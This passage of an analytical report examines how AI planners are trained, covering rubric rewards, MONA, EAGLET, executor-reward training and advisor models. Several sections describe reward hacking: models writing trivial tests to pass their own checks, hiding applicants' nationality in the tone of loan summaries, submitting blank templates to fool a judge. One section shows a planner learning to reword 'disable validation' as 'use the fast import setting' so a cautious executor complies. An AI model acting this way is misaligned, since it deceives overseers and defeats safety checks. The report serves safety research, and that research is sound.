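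It is less clear that the cleaner rubrics caused the improvement. In the comparison of three 1.7B models, the judge preferred the one trained on PaperGym overall in 58.1% of cases, against 28.2% for one trained on another dataset, RubricHub Science. The two datasets differ in many ways besides the overlap, and none of the three models was trained on the earlier study's rubrics. In addition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PaperGym's criteria, measured the overlap and scored the plans on the benchmarks, so anything it tends to miss could affect all three.

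In one of the paper's tests, criteria written from the question alone trained a slightly better planner than criteria written with the reference answer, scoring 13.2 versus 12.3 for the novelty of the method. A mixture of the two did best, at 14.2.

### Had the starting models already learned to act?

A planner trained with rubric rewards has had no action training only if its starting checkpoint had none. Both research groups started mainly from Qwen3, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest of these models did have action training, since according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) they went through reinforcement learning in which they used tools over many turns and received feedback from real execution.

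The smaller models skipped that stage. They learned by distillation, which means they were trained to imitate the large models' outputs. The planners in PaperGym therefore derive indirectly from agents, and may have acquired some of the agents' skills and dispositions, depending on what they imitated.

The case of Goel and colleagues is harder to settle because they started from Instruct-2507, an update released after the technical report. A footnote in Qwen's description of the update mentions access to function calling, a way for a model to use tools. The developers evidently tested tool use, but that isn't evidence of how they trained the model.

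This planner is therefore weak evidence for what a model can do without any action training. Goel and colleagues also suggest that their method mostly brings out planning ability the model already had, and some of that ability may have come from agent training. The method also worked on models from other developers, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 4.9% to 18.5% of rubric items and Gemma-3-4B from 12.0% to 16.7%, but the rewards still came from the 30B Qwen model. For a clean test, researchers would need a planner and a grader whose full training history they know.

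### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Planning often takes several rounds, in which a planner may ask a question, decide how to measure success and then revise the plan. If training rewards the whole sequence, the planner can learn to use an early step to make later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't want, through steps that work only in combination.

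MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its authors work at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action a in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ].

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum adds up all later rewards, with γ, a number from 0 to 1, giving less weight to distant ones. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's approval:

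r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model first writes the checks for whether the database move succeeded, then writes the migration script. An overseer gives the checks 0.9 for being correct but can't tell whether they cover every table. If the checks are thorough, the script passes 60% of them, for a total reward of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. If they cover only one easy table, the script passes them all, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore trains the model to write weak checks. Under MONA, the first step gets 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to weaken the checks. It also has no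 incentive to make them thorough unless the overseer's approval accounts for coverage.

### The test-driven development experiment

Farquhar and colleagues built almost exactly this situation with programming problems. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a problem and wrote ten test cases. A frozen copy scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The model being trained then wrote a program, and its score depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

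One experiment compared ten models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to ten trained with MONA. Both groups were rewarded in the same way and differed only in whether the program's score could influence the test-writing step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Their programs scored high in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models scored lower in training, but their programs did better on the good tests.

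The experiment used a model that writes and tests programs, so applying its results to planners is an inference. MONA also still required some execution, because the second step's reward came from running the program. The closest parallel is a planner that sets its own criteria for success, such as the threshold for going back to the old database.

A plan written in a single response is only one step, so the rubric training described earlier has no later reward for the planner to exploit, and MONA would change nothing. The planner could still pad its plan with details that raise its score from a weak grader. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks like this, so developers still need a good grader.

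### Where the approval comes from

An overseer can choose an approval score for an action in several ways. The safest is to predict whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive way is to predict how useful the action will be if the model continues. At the other extreme, the overseer runs the whole task and uses the result as the score, which is ordinary reinforcement learning and allows the same reward hacking.

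In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this as long as approval depended only on the summary. When approval depended instead on a frozen model's decisions from the summaries, the hidden signals returned. A planner scored on the results of a fixed executor could also learn to hide such signals in its plans.

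Approval can in principle produce excellent plans. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal strategy if the overseer's estimates match the value of the best possible strategy. If the estimates instead reflect how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the resulting model does at least as well as the expert. Approval can therefore produce better plans than imitation, which can at best equal the expert.

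In practice, the overseer's understanding limits what a planner trained with MONA can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. A planner trained with MONA may likewise never learn a good plan if nobody recognises it as good. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could still mostly detect and correct.

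### Approval learned from examples

Overseers can't score millions of actions, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the simplest of the original MONA environments. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. If it first blocks the camera with another box, it can score twice.

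Heath trained two classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended result and the other to predict a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

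The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed to do the job about 88% of the time. The comparison with the first two rows is limited because they come from data released by the original researchers, who trained for about a million steps, while the run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps. Heath mostly ran each setting only once, and acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

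## Training planners on what an executor achieves

A developer can train a planner by having an executor carry out its plan and scoring the result, instead of asking a grader whether the plan would work. The planner still only writes text. Developers train many of the models they call dedicated planners this way.

In the database case, the planner would write eight plans for a practice migration and a second model would attempt the move with each of them on a test copy. Let V(p) be the executor's average score when it follows plan p. Training then raises

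J = Σₚ π(p | u) · V(p),

where π(p | u) is the probability that the planner answers request u with plan p. If the executor switched off a check to finish the move, J counts that only if the final score does.

One score for a whole attempt can't show whether the plan or the execution was at fault. Most developers therefore freeze the executor's weights and train only the planner. *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, did the opposite and froze the planner, on the grounds that such sparse rewards are too ambiguous to train it reliably.

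A small planner can direct much larger executors. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model to split a problem into at most five steps and write instructions for models such as GPT-5. The planner received a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0.5 if the answer was wrong but the instructions had a usable format. The combined system averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 alone.

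The company Moonshot used a similar method for a commercial model. In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) trained an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among subagents, while keeping the subagents frozen. The orchestrator also calls tools itself, so it isn't purely a planner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system in its collection whose developer had publicly disclosed this kind of training.

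### EAGLET

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a planner called EAGLET that writes one overall plan before an executor starts work. They built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, a stronger model, read each training task with a record of a successful attempt, and wrote a plan that would lead to it.
2. Two executors tried each task with and without the plan. One was the ordinary 8B Llama model, the "novice", and the other was a copy that had been through action training, the "expert". The researchers threw out any plan that made either of them do worse.
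3. The planner learned to imitate the remaining plans and the reasoning behind them. (It may also have picked up some of DeepSeek's tendencies.)
4. In reinforcement learning, the planner wrote eight plans for each task, and the reward depended on how much each plan helped the two frozen executors.

For one executor, the gain from a plan is

G = 1{r_with > r_without} · (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The first factor is 1 if the executor completes more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise. The executor takes n steps without the plan and m steps with it, and the researchers set α to 0.2. The full reward is

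R = G(novice) + G(expert) + F,

where F is 1 if the plan has the right format and 0 if not.

Suppose the novice runs out of time after 30 commands when it attempts the migration alone, but finishes in 26 with the plan. The novice's gain is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. If the expert completes the migration with or without the plan, the expert's gain is 0. Adding the format point brings the plan's total reward to 3.07.

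Measuring how much a plan improves the executor's results avoids rewarding bad plans when a good executor succeeds despite them. When the researchers measured this gain using only the expert executor, the planner's benefit to GPT-4.1 on household tasks shrank by almost half. The expert needed so little help that its results showed little about the quality of the plans.

The bonus for speed is more worrying, because each step saved multiplies the gain by 1.2. Suppose testing the backup by restoring it on a spare machine takes one step and raises the chance of a successful migration from 82% to 95%. Skipping the test gives 0.82 × 1.2 = 0.984 for every 0.95 from the plan that includes it, so training would favour skipping it. Training would favour a one-step check only if it multiplied the success rate by more than 1.2. Si and colleagues reported no case like this, but they did find that higher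 values of α shortened the work slightly and lowered the success rate.

### What EAGLET's results compare

The researchers tested EAGLET on ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments), ALFWorld (household tasks), and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Executor | Alone | With EAGLET's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
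| The same model after action training | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

Every executor did better with the plans, including GPT-5, which was not used to train the planner. GPT-5 also took fewer steps, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4 on the first two benchmarks.

One test comes close to directly comparing a dedicated planner with a reused model. With GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, the average score was 75.5 without a plan, 79.5 when GPT-4.1 also wrote the plan, and 84.0 when EAGLET wrote it. The small dedicated planner led to better results than a much larger general model, but EAGLET had been trained on these kinds of task, while GPT-4.1 was only prompted. The researchers didn't test a fairer comparison, which would have used the Llama agent trained to act on the same tasks and then switched it to planning.

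Si and colleagues say that their method needs about one-eighth as much training as action training, based on the number of reinforcement learning iterations (about 50 for the planner and 400 for the agent). But for a developer with a weak executor, training the planner is much less effective. As the table shows, adding the planner to an untrained Llama executor brought the score to 59.4, whereas training the executor itself brought it to 82.8.

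The count also leaves out the training of the expert, the agent that took 400 iterations. A developer who had to train it first would need about 450 in all. The reward doesn't have to come from the expert, though. When only the novice supplied it, the ALFWorld score with GPT-4.1 fell from 84.0 to 82.7, although the expert had still helped to filter the plans. The saving in iterations is most useful to a developer who already has a capable executor or can't change the executor's weights.

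### Training only the planner in a team

EAGLET writes its plan once, whereas the planner in *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) revises its plan as the work proceeds. The system uses three models to operate websites. A memory manager retrieves notes from earlier successful attempts. The planner reads these notes and the current screen, updates the plan and names the next subgoal. An actor then turns the subgoal into a click or some typing.

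The researchers trained the planner and froze the other two models. After each attempt, a larger model reviewed the screenshots, the plans and the final answer, and scored the attempt 1 for failure, 3 for partial success or 5 for full success. It scored each attempt three times, and the most common score became the reward. The reward was based on the executor's results, but a model had to judge them because the researchers had no definite answer to check against.

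Training then compares attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 3, the mean is 3. The squared deviations are 4, 0, 4 and 0, and their average is 2, so the standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The advantages are therefore about −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Training makes the plans from the third attempt more likely and those from the first less likely, and the two average attempts have no effect.

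Every planning step in an attempt gets the same advantage, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is coarse. If the third attempt began with a useless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the steps that worked.

These are the average success rates over nine groups of web tasks for systems built from a 7B model:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no further training | 12.5% |
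| Single agent with reinforcement learning | 26.1% |
| Three models, no further training | 27.4% |
| Three models, reinforcement learning for the planner only | 35.1% |

Training the planner raised the success rate from 27.4% to 35.1%. The difference between 26.1% for the trained agent and 35.1% for the trained planner doesn't show that training a planner works better than training an agent, because the planner's system also makes three model calls per step and has a memory. The researchers filled that memory with successful attempts on four of the test websites. Splitting the work more than doubled the success rate before any training, so this scaffolding could account for the whole difference between the two trained systems.

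In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the three-part system and changed only what they trained. Training the planner alone gave an average of 48% across four websites, compared with 40% for training the actor alone and 41% for training one set of weights to do both jobs. Most of the advantage came from Amazon, where the system with the trained planner scored 68.3% and the other two each scored 48.8%. All three tied on Google Maps, and the shared model was best on Coursera. Judging by the percentages, each site had only about forty tasks, so the averages are uncertain. The researchers did not try training a separate planner and actor together.

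Another reason for caution is that the same model gave the rewards and scored most of the tests, so a planner could score higher by learning what that model rates highly, without planning better. On the one group of tasks with known answers, training the planner raised the 7B system from 41% to 44%. A newer 8B model fell from 54% to 51% on the same tasks, and its overall average rose only from 35.2% to 35.8%. The 7B result may therefore not hold for stronger models.

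### How much a larger planner helps

Wu and colleagues also tested which part of the system gains most from a larger model. They enlarged one part at a time and fitted the success rate y, in percent, to

y = a · log(x) + b,

where x is the number of parameters in billions.

| Part enlarged | Coefficient a | R², the share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 |
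| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 |

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so the predicted gain from enlarging the planner from 3B to 32B could be about 38 points (natural logarithm) or 16 (base 10). The ratios between the coefficients don't depend on the base. By this measure, enlarging the planner helps a third more than enlarging the actor, and nearly three times as much as enlarging the memory manager.

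Wu and colleagues call the planner the dominant factor. Their data support ranking it first, but the actor clearly matters too, since its coefficient is three quarters of the planner's. Each line also rests on only four models, and the size of the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is not public. The result concerns a planner's size and does not show whether it should have had action training.

### Advising a model that nobody can retrain

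Developers who use a commercial model through its maker's servers usually can't change its weights. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) trained small open models to advise such models, using the results the advised models achieved as the training signal. Their advisor is smaller than the model it advises and is trained for the role, whereas Anthropic's advisor tool uses a strong agent model as the advisor.

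In the simplest version, the advisor reads the task and writes advice, the larger model answers with that advice in its context, and the advisor gets a reward based on the answer. For long tasks, the advisor sees what the larger model has done and advises it again every few steps. In a third version, the larger model makes a first attempt and the advisor criticises it.

The researchers used the third version for calculating income tax. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the answers right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one. Without further training, the trained advisor also raised the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test set contained only 25 problems.

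For software repairs, the advisor earned nothing if the repair failed. If it succeeded after s steps, the reward was

0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − s)/40.

A repair in 20 steps earned 0.75, and one in 10 steps earned 0.875. With the trained advisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 14.4 steps instead of 19.1 and still fixed 61.2% of the problems. An untrained advisor saved slightly more steps, but the success rate dropped to 52.6%. The paper's abstract reports a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Flash. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a 17% reduction.

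Training the advisor improved results less than training the executor directly. In a translation test with open models, a 7B model scored 31.2 at the start, 39.0 with a trained 3B advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own answers. The gain with the advisor was about 70% of the gain from direct training. Translation is very different from planning a migration, and both methods were still improving when training stopped, so the proportion may not be the same for planning or after longer training.

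### No practice, but the same incentive

The safety case for a dedicated planner is that it has had no chance to learn, by trial and reward, how to get around obstacles. Rewarding the planner for what an executor achieves weakens that case. The earlier formula for an agent choosing between a shortcut and a cautious plan also applies here, with the model's own success rates replaced by V_s and V_c, the executor's average scores with the shortcut and the cautious plan. If V_s is higher, the planner learns to recommend shortcuts.

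A cautious executor can reverse this preference. Suppose the careful migration plan succeeds half the time. Reloading the failed table with the validation rules off would work 90% of the time, but the executor refuses to do it 70% of the time. Then V_s = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is less than 0.5, and training favours the careful plan. But the planner might also describe the same step as "use the fast import setting". If the executor then complies 95% of the time, V_s is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86, and training favours the misleading wording. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the planner occasionally produces the wording and receives a higher reward when it does.

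None of these studies counted how often executor rewards led to risky or misleading steps, so the argument rests on the form of the reward and on failures in similar systems. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write hints that help another solve mathematics problems. The first model could earn a high reward by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer, so they told it not to and added a judge to check for leaked answers. The Kimi Team gave its orchestrator a bonus for parallel work, which could encourage it to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. To guard against this, the team added a reward for finished subtasks. It phased out both extra rewards during training.

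A planner trained on a judge's scores could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model meant to propose research ideas learned to submit a blank template instead. The judge had been given the real paper's abstract, and it filled in the missing idea and awarded full marks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on evaluations of its own answers became less accurate as its reward rose, once training had gone on too long. It had learned to add empty assurances that its answer must be correct. Neither system was a planner, but the judge in *Planner Matters!* also reads the planner's own text. On a hundred attempts, its scores matched human scores exactly 88.3% of the time. That suggests it scores ordinary plans well, but doesn't show how well it would score plans that training had fitted to its mistakes.

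In one test of the Berkeley advisors, each user preferred a certain length of review, which the prompt didn't mention. The advisor learned these preferences from rewards alone and earned 0.94 out of 1. The experiment was designed for the advisor to learn them, but an advisor could learn a judge's blind spots in the same way.

The claim that such planners get no practice in acting is also too strong. Before training, the software advisor wrote general guidance on where to look and what to fix. After training, it responded to the same problem by advising one specific search command. An advisor that dictates commands and sees their results is practising something very close to acting, even though another model runs them.

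In related work on mathematics, *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B planner to write reasoning for a frozen executor and rewarded it when the executor answered correctly. Training raised the planner's accuracy when it answered problems itself from 46.5% to 65.6%. Solving mathematics problems is mostly reasoning, so the planner was already practising most of what it needed to answer them. Running a database requires other skills, which a planner might never learn without executing tasks itself.

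### Short tasks, frozen executors and human readers

Defenders of this kind of training can reply that the danger is limited for now, since most of these planners work on short tasks. EAGLET writes a single plan, so it can't use an early step to make later rewards easier to get, which is the problem MONA addresses. The planner in *Planner Matters!* could do this, because it revises its plan many times and every revision shares the final score, but each attempt ends after 15 steps. This protection will weaken as developers train planners on longer tasks.

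Freezing the executor also helps, because the planner can't make it more compliant and the two can't develop a private code together. But the executor's weaknesses also stay the same throughout training, which gives the planner time to find them. Asawa and colleagues found that an advisor helps most when it works with the model it trained with, because its advice fits that model especially well. Some developers train the executor too. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the executor to follow the planner's instructions and then trains the planner. An executor trained this way may be less likely to refuse a bad plan.

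Training with several executors makes it harder for a planner to exploit the quirks of one. EAGLET's reward uses two executors, and Nielsen and colleagues gave their planner a changing selection of models in a later stage of training. Developers can also test a planner with an executor it didn't train with. The software advisor that trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash still reduced the number of steps GPT-5 took by about an eighth, which suggests that it had learned something generally useful. However, a planner that had learned a trick that works on most language models would also pass this test.

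Human review has the broadest reach because someone can read every plan before it is carried out. In *Debate as Reward*, people found the blank templates by reading samples that had received full marks, and then fixed the judge. A reviewer would have more trouble catching "use the fast import setting", which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the setting turns off validation. Review also normally comes after training. In these experiments, the executor ran the plans automatically, and the reward had already shaped the planner before a user saw its work. Reviewers' objections change what the planner learns only if they affect the reward, for example if a plan gets no credit for a successful migration when it disabled a check.

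## How much planning ability depends on training to act

A planner that has never acted may write worse plans because it lacks practice. The evidence on how much worse comes from a general argument about agents, comparisons between fully trained models, and a few studies that test the same model before and after training it to act.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. One reason is economic, since a driver wants to be at the destination and good directions are only a substitute. People who check a system's advice also slow it down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, improving everything else can at most double its speed.

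This reason concerns who carries out the plan and has little to do with how a developer trains the planner. A dedicated planner can pass its plan to an automated executor with no person in between. Reviewing a plan also takes only a small share of the time when the job is long. If the operations manager spends one hour of a 50-hour database move reviewing the plan, skipping the review saves 2% of the time. If automation cut the whole job to two hours, the review would take half of it, and the company would be tempted to skip it whichever kind of planner it used.

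Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and thinking. Suppose the new database rejects batches above some size between 0 and 100,000 records. A model that reads about batches of random sizes needs on the order of a hundred examples to locate the limit to within about 1,000 records. A model that picks the next batch size itself can halve the range each time, so it needs only seven examples. Gwern cites a theoretical result that choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

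Acting can also fill gaps in the data. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work rarely show what happens after one. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it encountered positions that never occurred in the human games.

In what the essay calls a trivial proof, Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate.

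However, the proof compares the best possible systems, and a developer has a limited budget. Much of that budget may go toward training the agent in skills that do little to improve a plan, such as recovering from a mistyped command. Gwern adds a similar condition, that the agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help.

Gwern also counts as actions many choices that need no action training in this report's sense, such as which parts of an input to compute on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to learn from. Language models already make the first choice through a mechanism called attention, and a dedicated planner can reason for as long as its developer allows before it writes anything.

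The point about gaps in the data is the most serious one for planners. It applies fully to a planner that learns only from a fixed collection of written plans, but less to one trained with executor rewards, because that planner tries out plans no engineer has written and training reinforces the ones that work. AlphaGo's self-play supports learning from results, but choosing a move in Go is the same as carrying it out, so the example can't show whether a planner has to carry out its own plans.

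### What a planner can look up

Some of what an agent learns from results is also available to a planner at the time it writes the plan.

| What results teach | In the database move | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps fail | Restoring a backup fails if the spare machine runs an older version | Logs of earlier restores |
| How long steps take | Copying 36 million records at 5,000 a second takes two hours | A timed copy of one small table |
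| What tools really do | The import tool drops rows with invalid dates and gives no warning | A search of bug reports, or a trial import |
| What goes wrong on the day | One table fails the comparison | A report from the executor and a revised plan |

Looking things up works only if the planner searches for the right things. The manual may list the import tool's options without mentioning the dropped rows, and a planner that has never encountered a failed import might not search for the problem. Logs also contain little information about a tool the company is using for the first time. A developer could partly address this by giving the planner a standing checklist, or by having another agent investigate first and report what it found.

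### How small losses add up

Suppose again that a ten-step plan fails if any step fails, and that steps succeed or fail independently. If each step works 95% of the time, the plan succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 98% raises the plan's success rate to 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%, so a gain of three percentage points per step adds 22 points for the plan. With twenty steps, the same change raises the plan's success rate from 36% to 67%.

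Replanning can recover some of this loss. Let p be the chance that a step works and r the chance that, after a failure, a revised plan gets round it. The step then succeeds in the end with probability

p + (1 − p) · r.

With r = 0.6, replanning raises the weaker planner's reliability from 95% to 98% per step, so its plans succeed 82% of the time, the same rate as the stronger planner's without replanning. If the stronger planner is equally good at revising, replanning raises its reliability to 99.2% per step, and its plans succeed about 92% of the time. The gap between the two planners then shrinks from 22 points to about 11.

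The formula assumes that someone notices each failure in time to respond. If the import tool drops rows without a warning, nobody asks for a new plan. Revising the plan also won't help if an earlier step deleted the only good copy of the data. But the formula's assumption that failures are independent makes the 60% too pessimistic. Failures often share a cause, such as the Saturday billing job, and then they cluster in the same weekends and leave more weekends without any.

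Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured how much models benefit from seeing results as they go. In one setting, a model wrote a complete plan, with every tool call, before anything had happened. In another, it saw a partly finished task and what the tools had returned, and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged the answers with the help of reference solutions. These are five of the twelve models:

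| Model | Complete plans judged correct | Next actions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

All twelve models did worse on complete plans than on next actions. Some drop is expected because a complete plan has more places to go wrong. Most of the tasks also differed between the two settings, but the drop still appeared on 300 matched samples. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 55 points on complete plans and 20 points on next actions. A weaker planner that can work in short stages and see the results of each may therefore trail a stronger one by much less than its complete plans suggest.

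Short stages also helped when the researchers added tools that looked relevant but weren't. GPT-5's score for complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its score for next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

The benchmark also includes impossible tasks, some of which the researchers created by removing a tool. The right response is to decline, which GPT-5 did in 75% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. Action training alone can't explain the difference, because both companies train their models to act, though writing a plan for an impossible task does look like a habit of carrying on regardless. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Sun and colleagues did not compare any of them with its own earlier checkpoints.

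### Comparing finished models

Goel and colleagues trained a 30B planner with rubric rewards, and three language models graded its research plans. The plans scored about the same as Grok-4-Thinking's but well below GPT-5-Thinking's. GPT-5-Thinking was one of the three graders, which may have raised its scores slightly.

This comparison can't show how much planning ability a model loses without action training. GPT-5-Thinking differs from the 30B planner in size, data and amount of general reasoning training, as well as in agent training, and any of these could account for the gap. Wu and colleagues found that size alone makes a large difference to planners.

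*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) compares two ways Cursor organized coding agents in practice. Cursor first let many agents coordinate as equals, but they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The company then had planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them, and a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. One team organized this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

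Cursor found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for coding. This suggests that specialising in coding doesn't automatically make a model better at planning code. It doesn't show that planners benefit from less practice at the work itself, because GPT-5.2 was a newer model and OpenAI had trained it as an agent too. Lin also praised it for staying focused through long periods of autonomous work. The comparison didn't include a model without any training to act, and Lin gave no figures for the difference.

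The planners in this system also had to explore a codebase themselves, which suits an agent. They did not yet restart when their tasks finished, though Lin wanted them to. A system that rarely replans depends more on getting the first plan right, so Cursor's ranking of the two models might not hold for a planner that gets regular reports.

### Aider's architects

The coding tool Aider tried separate planners when most models had much less training as agents. Its announcements, up to *Alternative DeepSeek V3 providers* (2025), show how the idea developed. In September 2024 it introduced a mode in which an "architect" model describes how to solve a coding problem and an "editor" model turns that description into file changes. In December it recommended using QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, only as an architect. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 as architect and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor set a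 record on Aider's benchmark.

The split helped partly because early reasoning models were weak at editing. The Lazy Dev's *OpenAI o1 Release is so Reminiscent of Apple Events* cites Aider's results on an older benchmark, where OpenAI's o1-preview scored 79.7%, but only 75.2% when it had to deliver its changes in a compact format called a diff.

The January 2025 record was set on a harder test. According to Steel.dev's *Aider*, a system attempts 225 programming exercises, and after a failure it sees the test results and gets a second try. *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Willison, 2025) lists the leading scores with the cost of each run. AI Stats' *aider polyglot* gives the scores of the two partners working alone.

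| System | Exercises solved | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 51.6% | not listed |
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 56.9% | not listed |
| DeepSeek R1 as architect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor | 64.0% | $13.29 |
| o1 alone | 61.7% | $186.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, with extended reasoning | 64.9% | $36.83 |

With R1's plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 144 exercises instead of 116. R1's planning ability may not account for all of the improvement. According to PromptLayer's *Aider architect mode*, Aider noted that separating planning from execution can help even when the same model does both, because each step is simpler.

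The architect models probably had little training to act. *Compact Reasoning* describes the first stage of reinforcement learning for QwQ-32B, the successor to the model Aider tested, in which a checker rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and a server ran the model's programs to verify them. These rewards depend on results, but the model submits a single answer and doesn't work its way through a system command by command. The earlier QwQ may have been trained differently, and OpenAI published little about how it trained o1.

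Aider's results therefore suggest that a model with little practice as an agent can write plans that help an executor, provided it has had a lot of training in reasoning. However, the exercises were small and self-contained, so the plans didn't have to account for something like a billing job in another system.

The advantage of splitting planning from editing also faded. On Steel.dev's copy of the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 81.3% alone and 78.2% as the architect for GPT-4.1, a loss of about seven exercises. The pair produced no malformed edits and cost $17.55, compared with $21.23 for o3 alone, but by then o3 could edit well enough that handing the edits to GPT-4.1 hurt more than it helped. GPT-5 later scored 88.0% alone.

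In Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), more reasoning and training for the job both improved Devin, the company's coding agent. Devin performed better with the o1 models than with GPT-4o, but its best version used models that Cognition had trained further on its own data.

### The same model before and after action training

Testing the same model before and after action training removes differences in size and pretraining data. The gains can be very large. *Planner-R1* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on a planning task that required tools. Before action training, the 32B model delivered a plan in 41.9% of cases, but only 0.6% of its attempts met every requirement. The 8B model failed entirely. After training, both models met every requirement more than half the time.

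These numbers overstate how much planning ability a dedicated planner would lose by not being trained to act. *Planner-R1* attributes the early failures mainly to the difficulty of coordinating tool calls while satisfying all the constraints together. If another agent gathered the information, a dedicated planner would only need to satisfy the constraints. The training rewards also came from the same kind of task as the test, and a dedicated planner trained on that task with rubric or executor rewards would have improved too.

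Planning can even do harm before training. In *HiPER* (2026), prompting a much smaller model, a 1.5B Qwen, to plan before acting in simulated household tasks lowered its success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, possibly because it was poor at following instructions. Using the same prompt throughout reinforcement learning generally improved the final results, so a weak model may need practice to benefit from its own plans.

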